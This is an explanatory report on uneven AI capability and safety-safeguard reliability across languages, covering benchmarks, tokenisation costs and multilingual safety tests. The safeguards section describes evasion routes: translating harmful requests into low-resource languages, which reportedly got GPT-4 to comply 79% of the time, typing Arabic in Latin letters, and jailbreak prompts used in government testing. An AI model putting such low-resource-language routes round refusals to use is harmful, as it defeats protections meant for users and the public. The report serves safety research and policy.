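# How unequal AI reliability across languages could shape global adoption and safety norms

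## Why AI systems work and refuse differently across languages

Large language models are AI systems that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. Many will answer in a hundred languages or more, but the same model tends to be more accurate in English than in Amharic or Tagalog. The capability gap is the difference between a model's performance in English and in another language on the same tasks. Developers also add safeguards, which are training and filters meant to make a system decline harmful requests or handle them safely. The safeguard gap is the extent to which these safeguards work better in English than in other languages.

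These gaps may affect countries as well as individual users. Frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, come from a handful of companies. If those models work badly in a country's languages, its people may use AI less or turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Its government may then want different things from international talks on AI safety.

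### Speakers and web text

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for training AI, however many people speak it. A high-resource language has plenty of both raw text and labelled data, which is text that people have annotated or graded for some task. Mid-resource languages fall between, often with a fair amount of raw text but much less labelled data. These categories have no fixed boundaries. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that researchers use "low-resource" for languages with few speakers, few specialists, few datasets or little access to digital devices, and that some of these languages have millions of speakers.

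*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) contains the best-known classification of languages by available data. It sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes by counting labelled datasets in two large catalogues and using Wikipedia pages as a measure of raw text. The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The bottom class had 2,191 languages, which had almost no data and about a billion speakers in total.

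A newer grouping uses three tiers of ten languages. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, a language test built at the translation company RWS, combined measures of digital and institutional support with each language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers commonly draw on for training. Some of their figures:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages, 2026 | Tier |
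|---|---|---|---|
| German | 135 | 5.98% | top |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | top |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | middle |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | middle |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | bottom |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | bottom |

Tagalog has eight times as many speakers as Czech but less than a hundredth as many web pages. Even Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has almost four times as many pages as Tagalog. Burkert and colleagues attribute Tagalog's shortage to people in the Philippines writing mostly in English online. Arabic also has fewer pages than Czech, but it is in the top tier because the frontier companies have chosen to invest in it, so a shortage of web text does not by itself determine how well AI systems handle a language.

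Estimates of English's share of the web vary by source. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* attributes nearly half of the world's web addresses to English, and Common Crawl identifies about 41% of its pages as English. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from a group that studies languages on the internet, estimates only 22% for the million most visited sites, after counting the other languages that multilingual sites offer. Common Crawl's higher figure is probably more relevant to AI training, since developers train on what crawlers collect. As Burkert and colleagues note, automatic language detection probably also undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Tigrinya, so their true shares may be higher than the published ones.

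A language can also have plenty of raw text but little annotated data. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that Persian accounts for about 0.7% of crawled pages, enough to rank in the top twenty languages, and argues that its shortage is in annotation. This kind of shortage does the most harm in safety training, which relies on annotated examples.

### How a model picks up a language

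Training begins with a very large collection of text, mostly from the web, which software cuts into short units called tokens. The model's parameters start as random numbers. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. This stage, called pretraining, covers trillions of tokens. The model learns correct Czech case endings from the Czech pages in the collection, without anyone supplying rules of grammar.

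A model gets few such corrections in a language with few pages. Developers can train it on the same pages again, but *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025), a study of 774 training runs, found diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili after many repetitions. The effect of this shortage is visible in finished models. Burkert and colleagues tested more than 50 and found that translation quality rose closely with the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share (a correlation of 0.86), so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly similar gain. They also found that the penalty for low-resource languages was shrinking from one model release to the next.

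A model would be nearly hopeless at Kinyarwanda if it could learn the language only from Kinyarwanda pages. It does better because some of what it learns from other languages transfers. The model uses one set of parameters for all languages, and much of what helps it predict text, such as how an argument or a sum proceeds, is useful in any of them. Longpre and colleagues measured this transfer by comparing models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and a shared script helped more than a shared language family. For many pairs, though, the second language slowed learning of the first because the two had to share the model's limited capacity. They estimate that covering four times as many languages without getting worse at any requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74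 times as much training text, or nearly four times the computing, which gives developers a commercial reason to leave small languages out.

Facts transfer much less readily than general skill. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, made up 2,048 facts, among them that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They planted these in the training text of small bilingual models, up to 1,000 times per language, and then quizzed the models in both languages. For questions in language A they fitted the line

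accuracy = α + β_A·N_A + β_B·N_B

where N_A and N_B are the number of times a fact appeared in each language. The ratio β_B/β_A gives the worth of one appearance in the other language relative to one in the language of the question. Perfect sharing would make it 100%. In an English–Arabic model with 360 million parameters it averaged 0.9%, so a fact had to appear about a hundred times in the other language to do the work of a single appearance in the language of the question. In a model of 7 billion parameters it reached 5.9%.

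To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Almost nothing the model learned from one copy transferred to the other, so separate tokens were enough to prevent transfer even without differences in grammar, culture or data quality. When the researchers used a dictionary to map Arabic words onto English tokens, the ratio rose to 12.6%, a big improvement that still left most of the loss in place.

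These are small models. Frontier models share more knowledge across languages, but how much more is disputed. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) tested large models that work through a problem before answering. Accuracy was 13% lower when a fact's original language and the language of the question used different scripts, and the gap was statistically insignificant when they shared one. Part of the problem was matching names across scripts. Starting the model's English reasoning with the original spelling of a person or place recovered a good deal of the lost accuracy with little effort. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) likewise found that some facts learnt in English were available in Persian, but most were not. However, *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs* (Lasik, Dušek and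 Lango, 2026) reports that models cannot access much of what they learn from English when using other languages, and four of its six test languages (French, Italian, Polish and Czech) use the Latin alphabet. The study of scripts adjusted for the difficulty of each question and for how well the model reads each language, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Reasoning ability carries over between languages better than factual knowledge does, though unevenly. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) found that strong results in English did not guarantee strong results in other languages, and that the training method mattered most in languages such as Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. Training models to imitate worked examples often left their results in these languages unchanged or made them worse, while reinforcement learning, which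 rewards good answers, more often improved them.

### What tokenisation costs

A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from sample text. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) describes the usual method. The tokeniser starts with single characters, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats until it has perhaps 200,000 tokens. In "she shakes shoes", for example, it first merges "s" and "h". Because English dominates the sample, common English words become single tokens, while a word in Amharic or Shan may be split into letters or even fragments of letters.

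A sentence might take 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, so at $2.50 per million tokens, a million such sentences cost $50 to process in English and $150 in the other language. Models also write one token at a time, so at 50 tokens a second, the sentence takes 0.4 seconds to write in English and 1.2 seconds in the other language. The number of tokens a model can take in at once, called its context window, is also limited. A window of 128,000 tokens fits 6,400 of the English sentences and about 2,130 of the others, so a conversation or document in the other language runs out of space after about a third as many sentences.

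Measured ratios are both higher and lower than the one in this example. Churchill and Skiena compared 997 sentences with their translations. Under the tokeniser of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a 20-token English sentence becomes about 32 tokens in Hindi, 40 in Tamil, 118 in Amharic and 162 in Shan, a language of Myanmar. OpenAI's previous tokeniser needed about 97 for Hindi. The company fixed most of the problem for Hindi with a larger vocabulary, but Amharic still needs about six times as many tokens as English, and Shan about eight times as many.

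The same text can take more tokens in other languages than in English, and the gap is wider on some open-weight models. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) compares three tokenisers on 120 short programming lessons. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o and about 4.5 times as many on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, two older open-weight models. At GPT-4o's ratio, a 128,000-token window holds only as much Bengali as an 82,000-token window holds English. A school that runs a free model like Mistral-7B on its own computers would avoid fees, but the model would be slower and use more memory in Bengali than in English. Yoruba needed 2.37 times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o although it uses the Latin alphabet, so script is only part of the explanation.

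Newer open-weight models can reverse the comparison. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) reports that Amharic uses 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokeniser, but only 2.47 times as many on that of Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google. These ratios overstate the cost of saying the same thing, because an Amharic word often expresses more than an English one. Somide estimates that a busy chatbot on GPT-5 would cost $1.35 million a year in Amharic and $183,000 in English. Using Churchill and Skiena's per-sentence ratio of 5.91, the Amharic bill would be about $1.08 million, still enough to bankrupt a small company.

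High token costs and low accuracy are separate problems, and a language can have one without the other. Across 15 African languages, Somide found no correlation between token cost and GPT-4o's test scores. GPT-4o averaged 37% in Wolof, where the token cost was 1.52 times that of English, and 59% in Amharic, where it was far higher.

### How developers build safeguards

A model fresh from pretraining will continue almost any text, including instructions for a crime. Developers change this with further training. They collect harmful and borderline requests, write or generate suitable replies, and train the model on them. Then people or another model compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. Testers also try to get the model to produce replies it was trained to avoid, a practice called red-teaming, and developers use the successful attempts in the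 next round of training. Each step needs people or models that can judge text in the language concerned, and these are easiest to find for English.

Developers can save work by having a model draft examples and revise them against a list of written principles, or by translating an English set. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) warn in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* that translation misses harms particular to a place. In South-East Asia, "banana" is an insult for people of Asian descent who seem to have adopted Western values, and a translated list of English slurs would not include it.

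Filters are separate programs around the model. A typical filter is a smaller model that reads the user's request or the draft answer, estimates the probability that it is harmful, and blocks it if that probability is above a set threshold. The filter also learns from labelled examples, and if those are mostly English, it may miss a dangerous request in Zulu or block a harmless one. It adds less protection when it is weak in the same languages as the main model.

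According to Yong and colleagues, safety training against toxic or biased output carries over well between languages but training to refuse does not, and researchers cannot yet fully explain why. The danger is probably greatest in languages a model handles moderately well, where it can give useful help with something harmful but has had little training to refuse. Even within one language, models that behaved safely in standard Arabic script have produced unsafe responses when users typed Arabic in Latin letters, as many do online.

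Safety research has also focused mostly on English. Yong and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from the main language-technology conferences and workshops of 2020 to 2024 for "safe" and "safety". They found nearly 300 papers and discarded 28% as off-topic. Among the remaining papers, the number covering only English rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while the number covering any other language rose from 1 to 35. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Half of the English-only papers did not say which language they studied.

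The review describes this as a widening gap, which is true in absolute numbers but not in relative terms. The share of papers that looked beyond English was 14% in 2020, 24% in 2023 and 23% in 2024. The review also leaves out the machine-learning conferences and anything companies keep private. Its check on the companies is perhaps more telling, because of 24 leading models with a published technical report, 20 offered wide language support but only 5 reported safety training and red-teaming in several languages. Some companies may have done this work without reporting it, but outsiders have no way to tell. Meta's report on Llama 3, an open-weight model, covered red-teaming in eight languages. Other developers later adapted the model for Indonesian, which was not one of the eight.

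### From reliability to bargaining

A forecast that starts from these gaps and ends with international negotiations depends on four things being true in sequence. If each had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 24%.

1. Worse reliability makes AI less useful. This could fail if people do not notice the errors, or if those who speak a low-resource language simply write to the model in English.
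2. Lower usefulness slows adoption. Poverty, weak internet connections and high prices also slow it, often in the same countries, so a correlation between language and low use proves little by itself.
3. Other models fill the gap. The replacement might be an open-weight model, or a locally adapted one, meaning a model trained further to serve a particular language or country. It might also be next year's frontier model, if the companies improve quickly enough.
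4. The change affects what states want and can obtain in negotiations. Much depends here on the outside option, which is what a party gets if no agreement is reached. A government with a good local model can more easily walk away from a deal that offers access to foreign ones. A government without such a model has less leverage, and more reason to ask that foreign companies test their safeguards in its languages.

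## Tests of capability: how large the gap is and for which models

Researchers usually measure the capability gap by translating an English test and giving it to a model in each language. The most common choice is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects. Developers tend to report a relative score, the model's score in a language divided by its score in English. By this measure, the best models of late 2026 are nearly as good in Yoruba as in English. They do less well on tests that require carrying out a task instead of picking an answer, where the gap is clear even in languages with plenty of web text, such as Japanese.

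### Scores on translated knowledge tests

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, gives relative scores for 14 languages besides English. Yoruba, spoken mainly in Nigeria, has the lowest score for every model. In November 2026, its score was 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable of the four models listed, and 87.0% for Haiku 5.5, a cheaper one. Two earlier versions of the page, one published in October 2025 and an update published by June 2026, contain much lower figures. The table combines all three versions for five of the languages.

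| Model | Version of the page | Spanish | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 | October 2025 | 94.6% | 80.1% | 72.9% | 64.7% | 46.1% |
| Sonnet 3.5 v2 | October 2025 | 96.9% | 89.3% | 85.9% | 83.9% | 64.9% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | October 2025 | 97.6% | 94.2% | 92.4% | 89.2% | 76.7% |
| Sonnet 4 | October 2025, June 2026 | 97.5% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 87.1% | 76.4% |
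| Opus 4 | October 2025, June 2026 | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.2% | 89.5% | 78.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | June 2026 | 96.4% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 78.3% | 52.7% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | June 2026 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 91.1% | 79.7% |
| Opus 4.1 | June 2026 | 98.1% | 96.8% | 95.7% | 89.8% | 80.3% |
| Haiku 5.5 | November 2026 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | November 2026 | 99.0% | 98.5% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
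| Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 99.8% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |

Haiku 5.5 kept more of its English score in Yoruba than did Opus 4.1, which had the highest Yoruba figure on the June page. Three of the five models on that page were already marked as deprecated, so the rise since then reflects more than five months of development.

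The test also changed. The two older versions used professional human translations, and the November version uses Global-MMLU, which extends the test to 42 languages. Anthropic ran the newest models at their highest reasoning setting. It also left out questions that safety filters blocked or the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions behind each score. That exceeds Fable 5.2's 1.5% shortfall in Yoruba, so small differences at the top of the scale mean little. But the new test and settings probably can't account for a rise as large as the one from Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5.

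Very low relative scores overstate a model's ability, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If Haiku 3.5 scored 75% in English, its relative score of 46.1% in Yoruba would mean it answered about 35% of questions correctly, only ten points above guessing.

### From relative scores to wrong answers

A relative score near 100% can also mislead, since users notice wrong answers and not ratios. If A is a model's accuracy in English and R its relative score in another language, its error rate in that language is

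error rate = 1 − R × A

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports an average accuracy of 94.0% on Global-MMLU. Suppose a model scores 94% in English and 98.5% of that score in Yoruba, or 92.6%. This 1.5% relative drop in accuracy raises its error rate from 6% to about 7.4%, which is nearly a quarter more wrong answers.

Suppose a cheaper model has 90% accuracy in English and a relative score of 87% in Yoruba. Its accuracy in Yoruba is then 78.3%, so the error rate rises from 10% in English to 21.7%. The same relative score multiplies errors more when English accuracy is higher. With 99% accuracy in English, even a relative score of 98.5% would mean about two and a half times as many errors as in English.

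Gaps between languages are even harder to see in averages over many languages. The system card gives one figure for all 42 languages of Global-MMLU, which include Igbo and Chichewa. If a model did equally well in 41 of them and 25 points worse in the last, its average would drop by only 0.6 points. Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% and the cheaper Sonnet 5 averaged 89.0%, but the November table suggests that the difference between large and small models is several times greater in Yoruba than in Spanish.

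### More languages and other kinds of question

The size of the gap depends heavily on the task being tested. For *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate a dozen English tests, producing 3.9 million items in 61 languages. They then tested GPT-4o itself (the May 2024 version). Its average score on MMLU was only 2.3 points below its English score. The gap was 10.8 points on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and 11.2 points on MultiNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another. MMLU, the test whose results developers most often publish, had the second-smallest gap of the eight tests with reported GPT-4o results.

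A small gap can also mean that a model does badly in every language. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, scored less than one point lower on MMLU in other languages than in English, but its English score was only about 27%, barely better than guessing. The researchers had tested it before any training to follow instructions, by checking which answer it gave the highest probability, and this format suited it badly. In general, they found that larger models scored higher but didn't consistently have smaller gaps. The gap began to close only when a model's English score was near the top of the scale.

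On MuBench, GPT-4o did noticeably worse in Burmese and Tagalog than in English, as one would expect, but it also did noticeably worse in German and Chinese. MuBench counts an answer as right only if it matches the expected text exactly, so some of these drops may come from the form of the answers and not from poor understanding. All the models it tested are now old, so its results are more useful for comparing kinds of question than for judging the models available today.

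AfroBench extends testing further into low-resource languages, covering 64 African languages with 15 tasks and 22 datasets. Lelapa AI, a company that makes language technology for Africa, built it with collaborators. *How Well Do Large Language Models Understand Your Home Language?* (Shikwambane, 2026), the company's summary of the results, reports that scores rose with the amount of digital text in a language and that models specialised in one task sometimes beat large general ones. Lelapa sells specialised models, so it has an interest in the second finding, which may no longer hold for the newest frontier models.

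The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0, on *AfroBench-Lite*, a smaller version of AfroBench with 14 languages and 7 tasks. Every model scored higher in English than it did on average in the African languages. But Gemini 2.0 sorted texts by topic about as well in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic as in English. A business might therefore have been able to use AI to route customers' messages to the right department in these languages well before a chatbot could answer them reliably.

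### Agents in ten languages

An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as checking a calendar and then sending an email. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested seven agents on the same tasks in English and ten other languages. Each agent worked in a simulated phone containing an invented person's emails, contacts and appointments. For each task, a program compared the agent's actions with a list of the changes a correct solution would make, and an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's answers, checked any text the agent wrote.

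The researchers translated the tasks, the phone's contents and the expected answers with Gemma 4. They used a shared list of terms so that an apartment or a contact had the same name everywhere, because mismatched names could make a task impossible. Each agent had three attempts at a task, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Agent | English | Average of ten languages | Gap (points) | Relative score |
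|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 86% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 82% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 86% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 81% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 67% |

The three closed models had gaps of 9 to 10 points, and the four open-weight models had gaps of 12 to 18. None of the ten languages tested (Mandarin, Japanese, Hindi, Turkish, Indonesian, German, French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese) is low-resource, so the results probably understate the problem for speakers of Burmese or Amharic. Even so, the gaps are much wider than on knowledge tests. Claude 4.7 Opus kept 89% of its English score, while the older Opus 4.1 kept about 97% to 98% on the translated MMLU in the nine of these languages that Anthropic reports.

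One likely reason is that small differences add up over many steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time in English and 98.5% of the time in Hindi. It would finish 82% of the tasks in English (0.99²⁰) and 74% in Hindi (0.985²⁰), so a gap of half a percentage point per step would become a gap of eight points per task. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes.

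The pattern of failures fits this explanation fairly well. For the three agents the researchers studied most closely (Claude, GPT-5.4 and Kimi), errors with quantities were about as common in other languages as in English, but the agents made the wrong number of changes or wrote a poor reply in a larger share of runs. They also spent more of their effort looking things up and less acting.

The headline figures understate the loss of reliability. Claude's gap was 9.1 points in the headline results, but 14.0 points with one attempt per task and 17.5 points when it had to succeed in all three attempts. Someone who asks an agent to book a train usually gives it one chance, so the 14-point gap is closer to what that person would experience.

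### How much of the gap comes from bad translation

A translated test can make a model look worse than it is, since a badly translated task may be impossible for anyone. Caciolai and colleagues tried to measure this effect for Claude 4.7 Opus. They had an AI system compare failed runs in other languages with successful English runs of the same task and decide what had gone wrong. They attributed 55% of the gap to mistakes by the agent, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading errors. Five people then reviewed 140 of these decisions and agreed with 128. If the split holds for single attempts, the agent's mistakes account for about 8 points of Claude's 14-point gap.

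The researchers did not calculate the split for the other six agents, and the weaker ones may well have made more mistakes of their own. What counts as a mistake is also in some doubt, because the grading program failed any run with the wrong number of changes, even when an agent had only deleted an incomplete appointment and recreated it correctly. The researchers classed these runs as agent failures but described many of them as measurement flaws.

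Other cases are hard to classify. One task was to "delete my contact from the US" on a phone with two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with there being two, and Claude asked which one the user meant. Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian do not have to mark the singular, and in these languages Claude deleted both contacts. The study counts this as a translation defect. But a native speaker might phrase the request the same way and would then lose a contact they meant to keep, so a better translation would improve the score without making the agent any safer.

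Poor translation can distort scores far more than it did here. LILT's *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance* compares a plain machine translation of GAIA, an older test of agents, with a version that LILT's bilingual annotators corrected and adapted. The comparison covers Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese. Models scored 20.7 points higher on average on the corrected version, a larger difference than any gap in OmnilingualGAIA2. LILT sells translation and so has a commercial reason to stress this, but the result is still a good reason to distrust any reported gap based on unchecked translations.

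### Newer models and low-resource agents

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages on 699 tasks, including ordering food, planning trips and dealing with customers. Eight of the languages were low-resource: Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 51.3% of tasks on a single attempt in high-resource languages, which included English, and 44.8% in low-resource languages. GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 45.3% to 36.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 45.9% to 36.4%. Two models from Alibaba, the Chinese company where the study originated, each scored about 6 percentage points lower in low-resource languages.

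Mid-resource languages such as Hindi, Thai and Turkish were 1 to 4 points behind the high-resource group. For all five models except Qwen 3.7 Max, the further drop from mid-resource to low-resource languages was about as large or larger. Some of this drop may again be due to translation. On a scale of 1 to 5, the translations scored 4.28 for high-resource languages and 3.91 for low-resource ones, though an AI judge rather than a person gave the low-resource score.

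The kinds of failure also differed by language. In a sample of unsuccessful runs, Thai and Tamil had more cases than English or Chinese of agents misusing tools or getting stuck in unproductive loops. In shopping tasks, four of the five models needed at least about 1.5 times as many turns in low-resource languages as in English, probably because a product search fails when the name is spelt or inflected differently. Agents sometimes switched to English mid-task, with remarks such as "Let me check the weather now", which would confuse users who don't understand English.

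On one set of tasks, the models also used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English, with about the same number of turns. The tokenisation penalty described earlier therefore applies to agents too, and users in these languages pay more even though the agents are less likely to succeed.

*LoWAgent* (Monjur, Nisar and colleagues, October 2026) tested cheap models on six working websites, including a shop, a railway booking service and a government portal. Each site had identical versions in English, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu and Amharic, with translations checked by native speakers. The paper classes all four non-English languages as low-resource, though Hindi would usually count as mid-resource. The table gives success rates in English and the change in points for the other languages.

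| Model | English | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −1.5 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −6.6 | −7.3 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −8.9 | −11.2 | −15.6 | −14.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (open-weight) | 64.2% | −10.4 | −14.4 | −15.1 | −33.3 |

The three closed models performed similarly in English, but in Amharic Gemini succeeded in 79% of tasks and the two GPT models in about 69%. A company in Addis Ababa that chose a model by its English score could easily pick one that does worse in Amharic. The open-weight GPT-OSS-20B succeeded in only 31% of tasks in Amharic.

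All models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which a business might choose to save money but which doesn't give the best performance. It is unclear how much a higher setting would help, though when Caciolai and colleagues tried this with one model in three languages, the gap hardly shrank. In LoWAgent, a cookie notice and an advertisement that the agent had to close were a bigger obstacle than language. When the researchers added them, Gemini's score dropped from around 80% to below 20% in every language, including English.

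### What translated tests leave out

Translated test questions mostly cover topics that English speakers chose to ask about, and test developers often deliberately remove the rest. In MuBench, GPT-4o flagged about 48,000 items whose correct answer might depend on culture, and the researchers deleted them in all 61 languages. This makes the comparison between languages fairer, but it removes the questions that a model trained mostly on English is most likely to get wrong, such as those about local law, food or manners.

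Some evidence suggests that the best models know more about local matters than one might fear. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1 averages 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. That is only a point below its average on Global-MMLU. But the result may not carry over to languages such as Wolof or Lao, because most of the languages in MILU have tens of millions of speakers and AI companies regard India as an important market.

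Tests written from scratch in each language avoid this problem, but their scores are not comparable across languages. LILT had native speakers write 324 programming tasks in ten languages, including Arabic and Turkish. Claude Opus 5 completed 73.7% of them, and GPT-5.4, an older model, completed 31.9%. Nobody can calculate a capability gap between languages from these figures, because each language has its own tasks and English has none.

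Most people also don't speak or write in the language of translated tests. A single score for Arabic is little guide to how well a model handles Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic, or Arabic typed in Latin letters. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script "for optimal results", which implies that results are worse in other scripts. Many people also switch between two languages within a sentence. Han and colleagues imitated this by randomly replacing parts of each question with other languages. Small models often scored higher, since more of the question was now in English, but this advantage disappeared in larger models, some of which scored below their single-language average. This is weak evidence about how models handle the mixtures that people use in Manila or Lagos, because a question and its answers could include up to nine languages, which is unlike natural speech.

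When people talk to an AI system instead of typing, software must first turn their speech into text. If it transcribes nine requests in ten correctly, and the model then answers nine in ten of those correctly, the user gets a good answer 81% of the time. Omnilingual ASR, a speech-recognition system from Meta mentioned by Caciolai and colleagues, covers more than 1,600 languages, about 25 times as many as AfroBench or MuBench. For most of these languages, software can now attempt to transcribe speech, but there is no broad test of whether a chatbot would reply sensibly.

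Errors could do the most harm in answers to health questions. Anthropic's system card reports that Fable 5.1 scored 66.7% on HealthBench, which grades answers in 5,000 conversations with patients against criteria written by experts. The card does not break the score down by language, so a clinic cannot use it to judge whether the model is safe to use in Hausa. A high MMLU score in Hausa would be a poor substitute, since choosing one of four answers is easier than noticing that a patient has left out an important symptom.

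### Is the gap closing?

The gap between English and other languages on knowledge tests is closing fast. From Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 to Haiku 5.5, it fell from 54 points to 47 to 13 in Yoruba, and from 35 to 22 to 6 in Swahili. For the largest models, the gap is now so small that the choice of questions and the quality of the translations may affect it as much as the model does. These results cover only languages with published scores, and there is little reason to assume the same for the more than 2,000 languages that Joshi and colleagues found to have almost no data.

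The trend is much less clear for agents. GPT-6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.6 Luna, yet it lost more in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu and did slightly better only in Amharic. The effect of model size depends on how the gap is measured. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, Caciolai and colleagues found that the gap between English and the other languages grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest, and they conclude that it does not close with scale. But English scores also rose, and scores in the other languages went from about 55% of the English score to about 60%.

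Thinking of the gap as a delay may be more useful. In BabelArena, Qwen 3.8 Max completed 44.7% of tasks in low-resource languages, and its predecessor, Qwen 3.7 Max, had completed 45.8% in high-resource ones. The new model thus served speakers of Khmer or Telugu roughly as well as the previous one had served speakers of French or Japanese. If that pattern held generally, a government could expect its people to be served about as well as English speakers had been one release earlier, which is a much smaller grievance than permanent exclusion. However, one pair of models is weak evidence for the pattern, and the results for the two versions of GPT Luna are evidence against it.

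The delay is longer for people who can't pay for the best models. In Anthropic's November figures, using Haiku 5.5 instead of Fable 5.2 lowers the relative score by 1.7 points in Spanish and 11.5 points in Yoruba. The gap has nearly closed for people who can pay for the best model and want facts in a well-tested language, but it remains wide for those who rely on cheap or free models and for anyone who wants an agent to act for them in a low-resource language.

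## Tests of safeguards: whether refusals and warnings hold across languages

Most tests of safeguards give a model harmful requests in several languages and count how often it refuses. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a 2023 test in which researchers got GPT-4 to comply with 79% of harmful requests by translating them into low-resource languages, compared with under 15% in high-resource languages. The review concludes that a gap persists, but results from recent tests vary in its size and even its direction. In some, refusals fall by half or more in African languages, while in others several models are least safe in English.

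Much of the disagreement between tests comes from differences in what they count. A model that misunderstands a harmful request may neither refuse nor help, and this happens far more often in low-resource languages. Results also vary between models, often more than between languages.

Few safety tests focus on low-resource languages, where problems seem most likely. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 tests in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (2026). Nine of the 10 capability tests focused on low-resource languages, but only 7 of the 27 safety tests did.

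### The joint test by government institutes

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models from 2024, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. AI safety institutes and other public bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom ran the tests.

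The full English set had 699 prompts. Of these, 251 tried to make a model break its instructions (jailbreaking), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some prompts were harmless, to imitate ordinary use. The institutes produced over 6,000 translated prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. A third model graded the answers, and then people reviewed them. When the model and the reviewers disagreed, the reviewers' verdict counted.

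An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The institutes do not say which model is which. The better model's rate was above 80% in every language and the other's was above 60%, and all rates were within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language, since the two models' averages were 11 points apart.

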